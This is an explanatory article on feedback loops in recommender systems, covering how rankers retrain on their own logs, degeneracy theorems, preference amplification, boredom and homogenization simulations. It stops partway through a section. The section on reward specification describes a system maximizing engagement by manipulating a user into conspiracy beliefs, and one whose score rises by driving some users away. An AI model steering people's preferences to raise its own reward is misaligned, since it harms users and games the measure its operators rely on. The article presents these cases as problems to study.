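# Degenerate feedback loops and homogenization in recommender systems

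## How a recommender comes to train on its own effects

A recommender system is software that scores items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Shops use recommenders to choose which products to display, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. Most of these systems learn mainly from implicit feedback rather than by asking people what they like. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks, plays and purchases, that the operator reads as a sign of preference.

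A recommender learns from behaviour that it has partly shaped. People choose largely from what the system shows them, the operator logs their choices, and the next version of the system learns from the log. This feedback loop may drive one person's interests to extremes, which theorists call degeneracy. It may also make people's choices more alike than they would be under some baseline (homogenization), or concentrate everyone's attention on a few items. Researchers disagree about how strongly the loop has any of these effects on real platforms. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles from several disciplines and finds conflicting results and no settled vocabulary. Simulations are easy to repeat and adjust but rest on heavy assumptions, and the behavioural data that could check the simulations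 belong mostly to companies that are reluctant to share them.

### One turn of the cycle

Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, document the cycle in the feed of LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post, such as viewing it for longer than a set time, liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. The software combines these probabilities into a weighted sum that gives each post a score, applies some business rules, and shows the posts in order of score.

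The weights affect which post ranks higher. Suppose a long dwell counts 1 and a like, comment or share counts 5. A post with a 0.30 probability of a long dwell and a 0.02 probability of a like, comment or share scores 0.40. It ranks below a post with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.06, which scores 0.50. The social network X uses the same kind of sum over a longer list of responses. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's model predicts 15 types of response, including unwelcome ones such as blocking or reporting an author.

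The log then records whether the member reads, likes or scrolls past the post. LinkedIn logs each impression, meaning one post shown to one member, and uses it as a training example labeled with the member's actions. The older of the two ranking models that Hertel and colleagues describe was first trained on three weeks of this data and then updated daily with new data. Its training data included only a tenth of the impressions that drew no click. Its successor also updates daily and takes as input a history of up to 1,000 recent impressions for each member.

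Other operators retrain on other schedules. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes an update every two weeks on the previous 14 days of clicks and purchases, while the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a daily update on the same day's interactions. Frequent retraining is useful because new items arrive constantly and tastes change with the season. In RecGPT, incremental training improved by about 1% the rate at which the top 30 predictions contained the right one.

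If the ranker keeps a post out of every feed, the log records no impression and the model gets no training example from it, however members would have responded to it. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out that lenders likewise learn about repayment only from people who received a loan, and that predictive policing software records crime only where police patrol.

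### From behaviour to scores

Recommenders score items in two broad ways. Content filtering matches descriptions of items to a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering uses only past behaviour and assumes that people who agreed before will agree again. In its simplest form, it finds users who liked the same films as Ana and recommends whatever else those users liked. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, credit the term "collaborative filtering" to the developers of Tapestry, which they call the first recommender system.

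Matrix factorization does this more compactly. Imagine a large table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating or a click in the few cells that have one. The method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, a vector, and picks the numbers so that multiplying the two vectors reproduces the known cells:

score = user vector · item vector

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, each vector could have two numbers, which might turn out to track comedy and drama. Ana's vector is (0.9, 0.1), film P's is (0.8, 0.2) and film Q's is (0.1, 0.9). P scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for Ana and Q scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so P goes to the top of her page. The dimensions come out of the fitting, and nobody labels them in advance. Real systems typically use 20 to 100.

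Fitting minimizes the squared differences between predicted and recorded values, with a penalty that keeps the vectors' entries from growing too large. A common procedure goes through the records one at a time and adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce each error. Say Ana watches P and the log records a 1. The prediction was 0.74, so the error is 0.26. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty and the change to P's own vector, Ana's vector becomes about (0.921, 0.105). P now scores 0.758 for her and Q scores 0.187. The gap between the two scores has widened slightly, although Ana has had no chance to watch Q.

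Suppose we add film R, which no user has ever seen. In Koren and colleagues' version for ratings, the sum of errors includes only known cells, none of which involve R. Fitting therefore leaves R's vector where it started or, if the penalty covers every vector, shrinks it to zero. With a zero vector, R scores zero for every user, which won't put it at the top of any page, so the next log will contain nothing about R either.

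Implicit feedback makes the problem worse because a missing click can be mistaken for evidence of a user's taste. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, observe that a user may not click an item because they saw it and passed or because they never saw it. Methods that enter a zero in both cases count missing exposure as dislike, and they usually compensate by giving all the zeros less weight. Liang and colleagues instead add exposure to the model as a separate variable. If a user was never exposed to an item, the probability of no click is 1 regardless of the user and item vectors, so the missing click is not evidence about either. They give the example of someone who eats out in New York, whose taste can be partly inferred from the New York restaurants they avoid but hardly at all from the Las Vegas ones.

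Current systems have moved on from plain matrix factorization. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the "two-tower" design as today's standard, in which one neural network produces the user's vector, another produces the item's, and the score is typically still their dot product. The networks also take in descriptions of users and items, which helps them score a new film before anyone has watched it. Past exposure still affects scores in other ways. LinkedIn's engineers found that they needed measures of a post's existing popularity, which are one source of the popularity bias that favours items already in circulation.

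### Data, behaviour and preferences

Suppose Ben likes comedies and dramas equally, and a recommender fills his page with comedies. This may change the data, his behaviour and his preferences. The data change at once, because the log now records impressions of comedies but none of dramas. His behaviour changes if he watches more comedies than he would have found on his own. His preferences change only if he comes to like comedy more than he did, so that he would choose it over drama on a page offering both.

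Pagan and colleagues treat these as separate loops, each able to run without the others. Their example for behaviour is viewing time, which depends on what the system suggested even if the suggestion didn't affect the viewer's interests. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) model users whose choices depend on the order of a list, although their preferences are fixed. Each user multiplies the value they see in an item by a discount for its place in the list, then picks the item with the highest result. The discount at place n is n to the power −0.8, which is 1 for the first place and 0.57 for the second. An item worth 0.5 to the user in first place therefore beats an item worth 0.8 in second place (0.8 × 0.57 is about 0.46). If the two items swap places, the user picks the one worth 0.8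 instead.

Models of preference change add a rule for how content acts on the person. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple one, in which an opinion between 0 and 1 moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each piece of content:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × content

Their imagined platform shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds. This result depends on the rule's assumption that people drift towards what they see. Their paper concedes that real engagement is messier, since people also click on things that enrage them. The assumption does have some outside support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) cites an experiment in which seeing a fake news story made people more likely to judge it accurate later. Asking users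 for ratings does not avoid the problem, because a predicted rating on the screen can anchor the rating a viewer then gives. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* examined this effect in three laboratory experiments.

An operator cannot easily tell from the log alone whether Ben has come to love comedy or just clicks on whatever is at the top. This mixing of preference with the influence of earlier recommendations is called algorithmic confounding. Removing the recommendations would help to separate the two, because behaviour that depended only on the ranking should revert once the ranking is gone.

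*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers. A filter bubble is narrow exposure, in which the system selects limited content for the user. An echo chamber is a change in the user, whose interest in an item or category grows or shrinks through repeated exposure to it. Either can occur without the other. For example, a listener who gets only jazz for a year may like it exactly as much as before, and a user with a varied feed may grow more enthusiastic about one topic at every encounter. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Pappalardo and colleagues reserve "echo chamber" for groups and "filter bubble" for individuals. De Pasquale and colleagues use "echo chamber" for an environment in which a user meets only agreeable opinions, which is closer to what Jiang and colleagues mean by a filter bubble.

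### A score that its own subjects supply

Reward specification is the problem of choosing a quantity for a system to maximize whose increase is what people want. Recommenders usually maximize engagement, the amount of use a platform records. LinkedIn's new ranker, for instance, counted as a success because it increased time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% in a randomized comparison with the old one. The ranker did change behaviour, but these measures don't establish whether members were better off. The system also acts on the same users whose responses make up its score.

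*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through an extreme case. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first, so the first showing earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. Over ten rounds the system collects −100 + 900 = 800, and for any horizon longer than two rounds, the best policy under this scoring is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories. The same ten rounds are worth −1,000 by Bob's original values. The fault lies in the scoring, which judges each round by the values Bob holds at the time.

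How far this argument applies to systems in use depends on how they learn. It applies most directly to reinforcement learning, which maximizes total reward over many steps and can therefore favor recommendations that reduce reward now but make the user more receptive later. De Pasquale and colleagues report that such methods remain largely experimental in recommendation. A system trained only to predict the next click has no such incentive to change users, although repeated retraining may still change them.

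It is also unclear what should replace the current user's verdict. Judging everything by Bob's initial values would protect him in this example, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives and found that each either permits influence people would not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. They add that the influence can look welcome when the same numbers are used to describe a different situation. If the system drew Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, many people would consider the change educational.

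The score can also rise without anybody changing. Suppose half of a site's visitors click on 10% of what they see and the other half on 2%, for an average of 6%. If inflammatory content drives the second half away, the average rises to 10%, though the remaining visitors have gained nothing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes this kind of self-selection, which may register as better performance and so affect what the recommender shows next.

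### Measures of concentration and overlap

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of a few statistics, three of which describe how evenly consumption is spread across items. For example, if users consume four items 40 times in total, they might consume each item 10 times, or one item 37 times and the other three once each.

| Measure | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 37, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.675 |
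| Herfindahl index | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 0.50 bits |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 as consumption concentrates on a single item. With the n items ranked from least to most consumed, it equals the sum of each item's count times (2 × rank − n − 1), divided by n times the total count. In the uneven case the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the sum is −3 − 1 + 1 + 111 = 108, and 108 divided by 160 is 0.675.

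The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares. Four equal shares give 0.25, while one share of 0.925 and three of 0.025 give about 0.86. Shannon entropy is minus the sum of each share times its logarithm (base 2 gives bits). It falls as consumption becomes more concentrated, whereas the other two rise. Any of the three can measure individual diversity from one person's history or collective diversity from everyone's combined consumption.

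The Gini coefficient depends heavily on which items one counts. Adding four items that nobody consumed to the even case raises it from 0 to 0.5 but doesn't change the Herfindahl index or the entropy. Two studies of the same platform could therefore report quite different Gini coefficients just because only one of them included the unsold items in the catalogue.

The Jaccard index measures how similar two users' consumption is. It divides the number of items they share by the number of distinct items they consumed between them, so {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} score 2/4, or 0.5. The index can change while the Gini coefficient stays the same. If one user consumes {a, b} and another {c, d}, the Gini coefficient is 0 because each item is consumed equally often, and the Jaccard index is also 0. If both users consume all four items, the Gini coefficient is still 0 but the Jaccard index is 1. High overlap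 is not a fault in itself, since two people with the same tastes would overlap heavily even under perfect recommendations. Chaney and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap the same users would have had under ideal recommendations and count only the excess as homogenization.

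## When repeated exposure drives a user's interests to extremes

Jiang and colleagues prove that repeatedly showing someone the same kind of item can move their interest in it without limit. The conditions are so weak that almost any random response to exposure meets the milder of their two definitions of degeneracy. Their stronger result covers only about half the items in their simulation, although the paper applies it to all of them. Whether interests in a model become extreme, settle or fade into boredom depends mostly on what the model assumes a single exposure does to a person, and researchers have made quite different assumptions.

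### A model of one user's interest

The model has a single user, who has an interest μ(a) in each item a. An item may be a single video or a whole category, such as jazz. Interest can take any value, positive for items the user likes and negative for those they dislike. At each step the system shows a few items, the user clicks on some and ignores the rest, and their interest in the items they saw may then change. Their interest in one item does not affect their interest in another.

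Degeneracy means that interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Jiang and colleagues measure the distance over all items together, by squaring the change in each interest, adding the squares and taking the square root. If ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ is this distance at step t, the two definitions are:

weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

strong degeneracy: lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given number but may fall back below it. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given number. Each condition must hold with probability 1.

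The simplest version of the model leaves out chance. Each exposure changes interest by a fixed rule:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

Suppose Ana's interest in jazz starts at 0.2, with k at 0.05 and b at 0. Each exposure multiplies her interest by 1.05, so fifty exposures bring it to 0.2 × 1.05^50, or about 2.29. The paper's simulation uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−μ), to convert interest μ into the probability of a click, so Ana's probability of clicking on jazz rises from 0.55 to 0.91. Another fifty exposures take her interest to about 26, and she clicks practically every time. Further exposures keep increasing her interest exponentially but barely change her behaviour. Interest can move "arbitrarily far" partly because this scale is unbounded, and Jiang and colleagues note that their theorems also cover interest on a bounded scale if approaching either end counts as degeneracy.

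The constant b shifts the tipping point, which lies at −b/k. With b at −0.02, the tipping point is 0.4, and Ana's starting interest of 0.2 is now below it. Fifty exposures lower her interest to about −1.89, which gives a click probability of 0.13. If k is between −2 and 0, the same formula describes a stable taste, and each exposure brings interest closer to −b/k, whether it starts above or below that value.

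### What the two theorems require

Clicks are partly a matter of chance, so the theorems let each exposure change interest by a random amount. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that this change is zero or negative when interest stands at μ. Apart from a continuity condition, Theorem 1 needs only a threshold m such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for every μ ≥ m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for every μ ≤ m.

In words, interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, however small, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. The proof uses the fact that a long enough run of moves in one direction carries interest out of any interval from −B to B. Such a run has at least some fixed positive probability in every block of n steps, so with endless blocks it eventually happens. Since this holds for any B, the process is weakly degenerate.

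Theorem 2 guarantees strong degeneracy under two further conditions. No single exposure may change interest by more than some fixed amount, and the average change, written f̄(μ), must point outwards at the extremes:

f̄(μ) > ε when μ is large enough, and f̄(μ) < −ε when μ is negative enough,

for some ε above zero. Far from the centre, the outward push then adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random ups and downs largely cancel. Interest goes to plus or minus infinity and does not return.

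Both theorems concern an item that the system shows infinitely often. If an item's dynamics satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2, the system can prevent strong degeneracy only by showing the item a finite number of times. If it keeps showing the item, the choice of recommender affects only how fast the user's interest degenerates.

### Why an accurate recommender speeds things up

Jiang and colleagues argue that degeneracy happens fastest with a recommender they call the Oracle, which has an exact model of the user's interests and always shows the top-ranked items. It mostly shows items the user is very likely to click, and each click raises the user's interest further, which keeps those items at the top. A recommender with a less accurate model fills some of its slots with items the user ignores.

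The argument depends on what the paper calls the surfacing assumption: from some step on, the items for which interest grows without limit hold the top places in the ranking by interest, in order of how fast they grow. Suppose Ana's interest in folk music starts at 0.5 and grows by 5% per exposure, while her interest in jazz starts at 0.2 and grows by 10%. If the system shows her both every day, jazz overtakes folk after 20 days (1.35 against 1.33) and stays ahead. If the page has room for only one item, the Oracle shows her folk, the slower grower, every day, so her interest in jazz never changes and the assumption fails.

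The simulation adds chance and shows the same result. The system had 100 items and showed five at each of 5,000 steps. The user started with interests between −1 and 1 and clicked with the sigmoid probability. A click changed the user's interest in the item by δ, and an ignored impression changed it by −δ. Each item had its own fixed δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

The experiment compared five recommenders over 30 runs. The Optimal Oracle is given each item's δ and always shows the five items with the highest values. Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound) are bandit algorithms, which estimate click rates from observed clicks while still trying items with little click data. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest degeneracy. Its last two columns come from a separate 10,000-step experiment, in which the pool started at 100 items and grew either with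 the square root of time or in proportion to time.

| Recommender | How it picks its five items | Pool grows with √t | Pool grows with t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Highest δ | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Oracle | Highest current interest | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw from its beliefs about click rates | Degenerates | Levels off |
| UCB | Unseen items first, then click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Almost levels off | Levels off |
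| Random | By chance | Levels off | Levels off |

With the fixed pool, every recommender except the random one soon narrowed to about five items, and the user's strongest interests did too. The gap between the two oracles comes from the surfacing assumption. The Oracle starts with the items the user already likes best and keeps those that respond well to exposure, even if others would respond faster. Adding a little random noise to its ranking sped up degeneracy because it gave the faster-responding items a chance to surface. Adding much more noise slowed degeneracy again.

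The three recommenders that drive a user's interests to extremes fastest all return to the same few items for thousands of steps. Accuracy does not fully explain their speed, because a perfectly accurate greedy system can get stuck on items for which the user's interest changes slowly, and a slightly inaccurate system can change the user's interests more.

### Half of the simulated items do not run away

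The paper states that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item of the simulation goes to plus or minus infinity. One can check this by working out the average change per exposure. The change is δ with the probability of a click and −δ with the probability of no click, which gives

average change = δ × tanh(μ/2).

The function tanh has the same sign as its argument and levels off at 1 and −1. When δ is positive, the average change in interest therefore points away from zero and approaches δ in size, so Theorem 2 applies. When δ is negative, the average change points back towards zero, which violates the theorem's outward-drift condition. For example, with δ at −0.01 and interest at 1, each exposure lowers interest by 0.0046 on average. The researchers drew δ evenly from both sides of zero, so the condition fails for about half the items.

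Interest in these items hovers around zero. Each time the user clicks on an item they like, they like it slightly less, until they are indifferent and click about half the time. The spread is roughly the square root of the size of δ, which is at most 0.1 here. The simulation therefore includes a crude form of boredom for half its catalogue, which the paper does not discuss.

Yet these items satisfy Theorem 1. A click and a non-click both have positive probability at any level of interest, so interest can always move either way, and a long enough streak will carry it past any bound. But with δ at −0.01, interest that starts at zero takes more than 10^20 exposures on average to get as far as 1 in either direction. Interest can therefore be weakly degenerate and still remain stable for longer than a human lifetime, so proving weak degeneracy reveals almost nothing about real users. Only the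 drift condition of Theorem 2 distinguishes runaway interest from stable interest.

The error also affects the paper's estimates of speed. Its formula for the random recommender treats all 100 items as drifting away steadily, which gives a long-run speed of about 0.003 per step. Counting only the items with positive δ reduces this to about 0.002. The Optimal Oracle shows only items with δ close to 0.01 and moves interests at about 0.021 per step. The correction therefore leaves the order of the five recommenders unchanged but widens the gap between the fastest and the slowest.

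Contrary to the paper's claim, the Optimal Oracle does not maximize clicks in the long run, because it ignores the user's current interest and a positive δ amplifies dislike as readily as liking. If interest in an item with δ = 0.01 starts at −0.2, it has only about a 2% chance of ending up positive. Roughly half the items the Optimal Oracle picks start below zero, and the user ends up almost never clicking most of those. Jiang and colleagues report this downward drift in their plots. A system designed to maximize clicks would do better to pick items with a slightly lower δ and a positive starting interest.

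### Why the supply of new items must keep pace

Limiting how often each item appears requires a growing pool. With five slots per step, the system makes 50,000 exposures in 10,000 steps. If no item may appear more than 20 times, it needs at least 2,500 items by then, and twice as many by step 20,000. A pool that grows more slowly than linearly with time will eventually force the system to break any fixed limit. The pool in the table, which starts with 100 items and grows with the square root of time, has 600 items after 10,000 steps. Each has appeared 83 times on average, and that average keeps rising.

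In the growing-pool experiment, the curve for random choice with square-root growth looks flat because the drift is slow, and the counting argument implies that the drift continues. One of the original items appears about 130 times in 10,000 steps, and because δ is at most 0.01, interest in it can move by at most 1.3. Even with proportional growth, random choice keeps showing an old item, though less and less often. The item appears about six times in the first 10,000 steps and about eleven times in the first million. Proportional growth makes it possible to limit repetition, but the system still has to enforce a limit. The two oracles don't limit repetition, and they degenerate however many new items arrive.

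A large fixed pool delays degeneracy for some recommenders. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each item once, and its degeneracy had not accelerated after 5,000 steps. With the oracles, degeneracy was faster in larger pools, because they contain more items with extreme δ.

Proportional growth is a realistic condition for single posts or songs, since a busy platform adds them all the time. But Jiang and colleagues also let "item" stand for a category, and new musical genres or political positions don't appear at a constant rate per recommendation. A feed could keep showing a person different videos, thousands of them, all on the same topic.

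### When liking one item spills over to others

The theorems also treat items as unrelated, so coming to love one jazz record does not change how a user feels about another. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this contradicts the basis of collaborative filtering. They also object to the assumption that the system shows every item infinitely often, with no account of how it chooses what to show. In their model, a matrix factorization system shows high-scoring items more often and updates the user's vector after each response.

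The user in this model always runs slightly ahead of the system. For an item with score s, the system predicts that the user will like it with the sigmoid probability σ(s). The true probability differs by

γ × α × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

where γ is the user's sensitivity and α is a factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1 (it equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones). With γ at 0.5 and a score of 0.2, the system predicts 0.55 and the truth is 0.65. The system corrects its estimate upwards, the higher score moves the user's true liking up again, and the chase goes on. Provided the items' features span every dimension of the vectors, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only resting point is a vector of zeros, a user with no preferences at all. From any other starting point the user's vector gets longer at every step of the averaged dynamics.

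The vector gets longer at every step, but the increase can be very small. The factor e^(−s²) shrinks very quickly, which represents people with firm opinions. At a score of 3, the system predicts 0.953, and the true value is only 0.00002 higher. The vector's length may have no upper limit, but it grows very slowly once the user likes or dislikes things with near certainty.

A more troubling problem is that the formula makes the user's true taste depend on the system's score, even for items the user has never seen. The scores can settle only where prediction and true taste agree, and under the formula they agree only at zero. This result follows from the assumption that people always overshoot the system's estimate in the direction they already lean. Kalimeris and colleagues base that assumption on an analogy with models of political opinion and do not estimate it from behaviour.

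In their simulations, they labeled a small part of a synthetic catalogue of 100,000 items as problematic and started with users whose tastes leaned towards it. The probability of showing these users problematic items kept rising, even when only one item in a thousand was problematic. A model of unrelated items cannot show this effect, because it depends on ordinary items with features similar to those of the problematic ones. When a user liked these ordinary items, the user's vector moved and the problematic items rose in the ranking.

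Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. Each of the two groups had 37,000 users, for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. In the treatment group, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. These users saw progressively fewer of them than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The fall in exposure follows directly from the lower scores, and the experiment did not measure users' preferences. If anything, the rise in interactions fits poorly with the model, in which people come to like what they see more of. It suggests that the system had been showing these users more of this material than they wanted.

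### Tastes that stay within bounds

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) keeps the idea that people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, but fixes the length of the user's vector at 1, so only its direction can change. If the system shows one item repeatedly, the user's vector turns towards that item when their initial affinity for it is positive, and towards its exact opposite when it is negative. With a constant step size η, the tangent of the angle between user and item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at every exposure.

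Suppose η is 0.1 and the user's affinity for the item, on a scale from −1 to 1, starts at 0.2. It reaches 0.47 after 10 exposures, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. The affinity stays bounded, but by then little remains of the user's original taste. The recommender's task becomes almost trivial, since it only has to find any item the user slightly likes and repeat it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore set a different goal of recommending things people enjoy while leaving their preferences unchanged. They give an algorithm that approximately does this when the catalogue is varied enough. It mixes items so that their effects on the user's taste cancel out. For example, two items that lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's taste, shown equally often, leave its direction unchanged on average.

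Interests develop differently if exposure draws people towards an item whether or not they like it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) uses this rule, as does De Pasquale and colleagues' example of drifting opinions. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, though, the steps get smaller over time because established preferences are harder to shift. Since a user's taste only ever moves towards existing items, it ends up inside the region that the items span.

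Where a user's taste ends up depends on how strongly the system favours high scores. Lankireddy and colleagues control this with a parameter a, which is 0 for a system that recommends at random and very large for one that always shows its top item. They prove that below a certain value of a there is exactly one resting point, so all users end up with the same taste wherever they started. Above that value there may be several resting points. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes converged to one point when a was 7 but ended up at different points when a was 8. This is a small change in how the system recommends, since an item that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.0 times as likely to be shown when a is 7 and about 2.2 times as likely when a is 8.

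At any equilibrium, the system's estimate of the user's taste is exactly right, even though the algorithm treats preferences as fixed and has been shifting them all along. An operator who checked predictions against behaviour would find no error, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a recommender has changed its users' tastes.

A recommender can also drive a user's opinion to extremes when that opinion would otherwise settle. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models users whose inner beliefs keep pulling their opinions back, so all opinions settle without a recommender. The recommender chooses content to maximize engagement, measured as agreement between content and opinion, minus penalties for things like polarization and content far from the user's current view. For one user and one topic, with an inner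 pull of strength 0.5, the opinion returns to the inner belief if the content always matches the current opinion, but grows exponentially if the content is always twice as strong. The threshold is content 1.5 times as strong as the current opinion.

Mariano and Frasca derive a condition on the weights that guarantees that a best policy exists and keeps opinions bounded. If the penalties on polarization, departure from the baseline, intensity of recommendation and mismatch with current opinion each have weight 1, and the penalty on differences between neighbours is zero, the engagement weight must stay below about 2.9. Above that, the best policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no best policy, only a series of ever better ones. These results assume that the platform can always find more extreme content to recommend. With a finite catalogue, opinions could not grow without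 limit.

### Boredom as a counterforce

Most of these models leave out boredom, in which a person tires of something they enjoyed at first. In these models, repetition can deepen a dislike but rarely weakens a liking. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) instead takes its rules from psychology, and the effect of repetition depends on the rule. Under its mere-exposure rule, familiarity increases liking, and engagement can rise with repetition. Under another rule, preference responds to surprise, the difference between what the user got and what they expected. Good recommendations raise expectations until nothing surprises the user. After that, a chance disappointment is enough to weaken the preference, and engagement declines.

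Repeated exposure can increase a person's interest at first and reduce it later. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, summarizes a model from a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in which enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls. To illustrate how this differs from self-reinforcing interest, suppose familiarity F runs from 0 to 1, enjoyment is 4F(1 − F), and each play of a song closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full familiarity. For a listener who starts with a familiarity of 0.1, enjoyment rises from 0.36 to 0.99 after three plays, close to the maximum of 1, then falls to 0.35 after ten. A recommender that stopped after three plays would record growing interest and miss the later decline.

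Knight's main concern is that engagement reflects both quality and familiarity. Few clicks on an unfamiliar style may mean that it is bad or that listeners haven't heard enough of it yet. In Knight's example, an algorithm that tested hip-hop on disco and funk listeners in 1978 would have found low engagement and dropped it, correctly predicting what they would play that month. Platforms usually run such tests for weeks or months, but tastes in genres develop over years. A platform may also take current tastes as given when its own past recommendations produced them. Its predictions can then be very accurate as long as it keeps making the same kinds of recommendations, and its data won't show that different ones would have served listeners better. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

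Knight's model and the one by Jiang and colleagues give different results on noise and catalogue size. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a small amount of noise speeds up degeneracy under the Oracle, because it uncovers items in which the user's interest grows faster. In Knight's, a moderate amount of noise makes listeners better off in the long run, because it lets overplayed music rest and gives unfamiliar music time to grow on people. A larger catalogue slows degeneracy under Jiang and colleagues' bandit algorithms, but Knight finds that it leaves listeners worse off, since the platform has more familiar music to rotate through and need not try anything else. Jiang and colleagues measure distance from the user's initial interests, whereas Knight measures enjoyment, and both can increase when a listener learns to love hip-hop.

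Designers who account for boredom have a reason to vary what they recommend. *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) considers sessions that end as soon as the user rejects a recommendation. Repeating past successes soon bores the user and ends the session, so the paper's algorithms learn how much repetition of each item each user tolerates and space out the repeats. Limits of this kind would also hold back runaway interest, but these apply only to single items, so a system could satisfy them while rotating through a hundred videos on one topic.

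Experimental evidence on how tastes respond to repetition is thin. In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), subjects chose repeatedly between musical styles and reported their satisfaction after each choice. The researchers fitted models in which people discover their tastes by listening and grow tired of what they hear. In the best of these models, people explored at random, but less over time. Subjects choosing between unfamiliar styles explored more at the start than those choosing between familiar ones, and both groups kept exploring to the end. This looks more like gradual learning with satiation than a rush towards one favourite. But the subjects picked the music themselves, so the experiment does not test what happens when a recommender narrows their choices.

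Knight cites superhero films as an example of satiation with a whole category. 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which none of them took more than $700 million worldwide. This would fit with audiences tiring of a genre as well as of single titles, though takings also depend on which films the studios released that year.

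## Simulated communities in which users become more alike

While the models of runaway interest follow one person whose tastes change, Chaney and colleagues simulate a community of 100 people whose tastes stay fixed, so they can become more alike only in what they consume. They report that recommenders retrained on behavior they have already influenced make users more alike than ideal recommendations would, without a matching gain in the value users get. A second team later rebuilt the simulation and found that part of this result depends on which users are compared. When the team paired like-minded users in another reasonable way, two of the recommenders made the paired users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

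### Choices that recommendations have already influenced

Algorithmic confounding takes its name from statistics, where a confounder is something that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For a recommender, the cause is a recommendation and the effect is the user's choice. The user's preferences influence both, because they shaped the past choices on which the recommendation is based and also shape the present choice.

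Confounding distorts the testing of recommenders as well as their training. Suppose viewers like comedies and dramas equally and watch half of whatever they are shown. The old recommender showed 90 comedies and 10 dramas, so the log holds 45 views of comedies and 5 of dramas. When tested against this log, a new recommender that shows only comedies can match up to 45 of the 50 views, while one that shows only dramas can match at most 5, even though viewers would have been equally happy with either. Chaney and colleagues expect the same bias in public research data. Many researchers test recommenders on ratings released by MovieLens, a film site that runs on collaborative filtering, and these ratings probably favour other collaborative filtering systems.

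### Users who know their tastes but read from the top

Each simulated user would get a certain utility from each item, between 0 and 1, which has two parts:

utility = part known to the user + part unknown to the user

The platform has no access to either part. A user's preferences and an item's attributes are each a list of 20 numbers that sum to 1, and the utility is very close to the dot product of the two lists. When users choose, the rank discount described earlier (place to the power −0.8) applies to the part known to the user. Each user picks one item at every step and never repeats an item.

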